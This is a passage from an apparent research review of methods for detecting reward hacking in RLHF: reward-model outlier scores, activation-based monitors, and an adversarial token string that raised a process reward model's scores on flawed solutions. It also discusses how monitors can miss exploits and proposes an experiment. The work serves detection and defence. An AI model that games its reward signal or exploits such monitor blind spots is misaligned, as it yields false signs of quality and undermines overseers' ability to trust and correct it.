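Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for unusual answers. They train a reward model, InfoRM, whose internal summary of an answer keeps what predicts human preferences and discards as much else as possible. They then measure how far each new answer's summary lies from those of answers written before reinforcement learning. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much the original summaries vary in each direction:

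D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Here z is the new summary, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the original summaries. If the summaries follow a normal distribution, D² has a known distribution, so each answer gets a p-value. Miao and colleagues flag answers with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01, and use the share flagged to measure how severe the hacking is. At that threshold, about 1% of answers should be flagged if the distribution of summaries hasn't changed.

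Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 identified as hacked stood out clearly, while normal answers after training did not. This evidence is much broader than for any temporal check. But the method again measures distance from earlier behaviour, so a language model that improved in an unfamiliar way might also trigger it. The comparison with normal answers makes this less likely, though it doesn't match the two groups for how far the policy had moved.

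Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, examine the language model that writes the answers, rather than the reward model. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. A simple classifier uses the model's internal activity at each token to estimate which copy is writing, and the average of these estimates determines how the whole answer is classified. They tested the classifier on copies trained on mixtures of the two datasets.

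F1 measured how well the verdicts matched GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers. It is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that were right and the share of hacked answers detected. With 5% hacking examples in the training data, F1 was 0.76 for Llama, 0.90 for Qwen and 0.91 for Falcon. The signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's, so how early a monitor could step in depends on the model.

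Both this monitor and a temporal check work before an answer is finished, but only the monitor needs examples of hacking to learn from. It may detect the style of the hacking dataset as well as hacking itself, because the two copies learnt from different kinds of text.

None of these methods can detect an exploit in text that nobody has sampled. Tiwari and colleagues searched for a string of 100 tokens that would raise the Skywork PRM's score when added to flawed solutions. On problems not used in the search, the string they found raised the average score from 0.305 to 0.924. A branching test would practically never sample that string from an ordinary language model, so the PRM could pass despite the weakness. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to find exploits in a fixed reward model and another to recognise them from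 the reward model's internal activity. The second model then reduces the reward for suspicious answers during training. Consistency checks could similarly sample continuations from a policy trained to exploit the scorer.

### The missing experiment

A search found no studies that measured temporal violations before or during over-optimisation and reported how well the violations predicted it or how often they gave false alarms. The case for using violations as a warning therefore rests on arguments like those above and on experiments that measured something else.

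Choudhury's game would be a good place to start because success is easy to measure and the decline begins at a known point. An experimenter could save the agent every 20 training steps, have each version play the same tasks, and compute the drift at each turn, the fall in score after selection, and the final gap between score and outcome. If the drift or the fall in score changed well before success peaked, and did so consistently across repeated runs, that change would count as a warning. If only the final gap changed, the check would be no better than measuring success directly.

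The experiment would also need runs in which the agent improves without hacking, matched to the hacking runs by how far the policy has moved. The fixed PRM should drift in those runs too, as in the two-branch example. Testing each saved agent with both the fixed PRM and one retrained on that agent's games would help separate the effect of the changed policy from errors that survive retraining.
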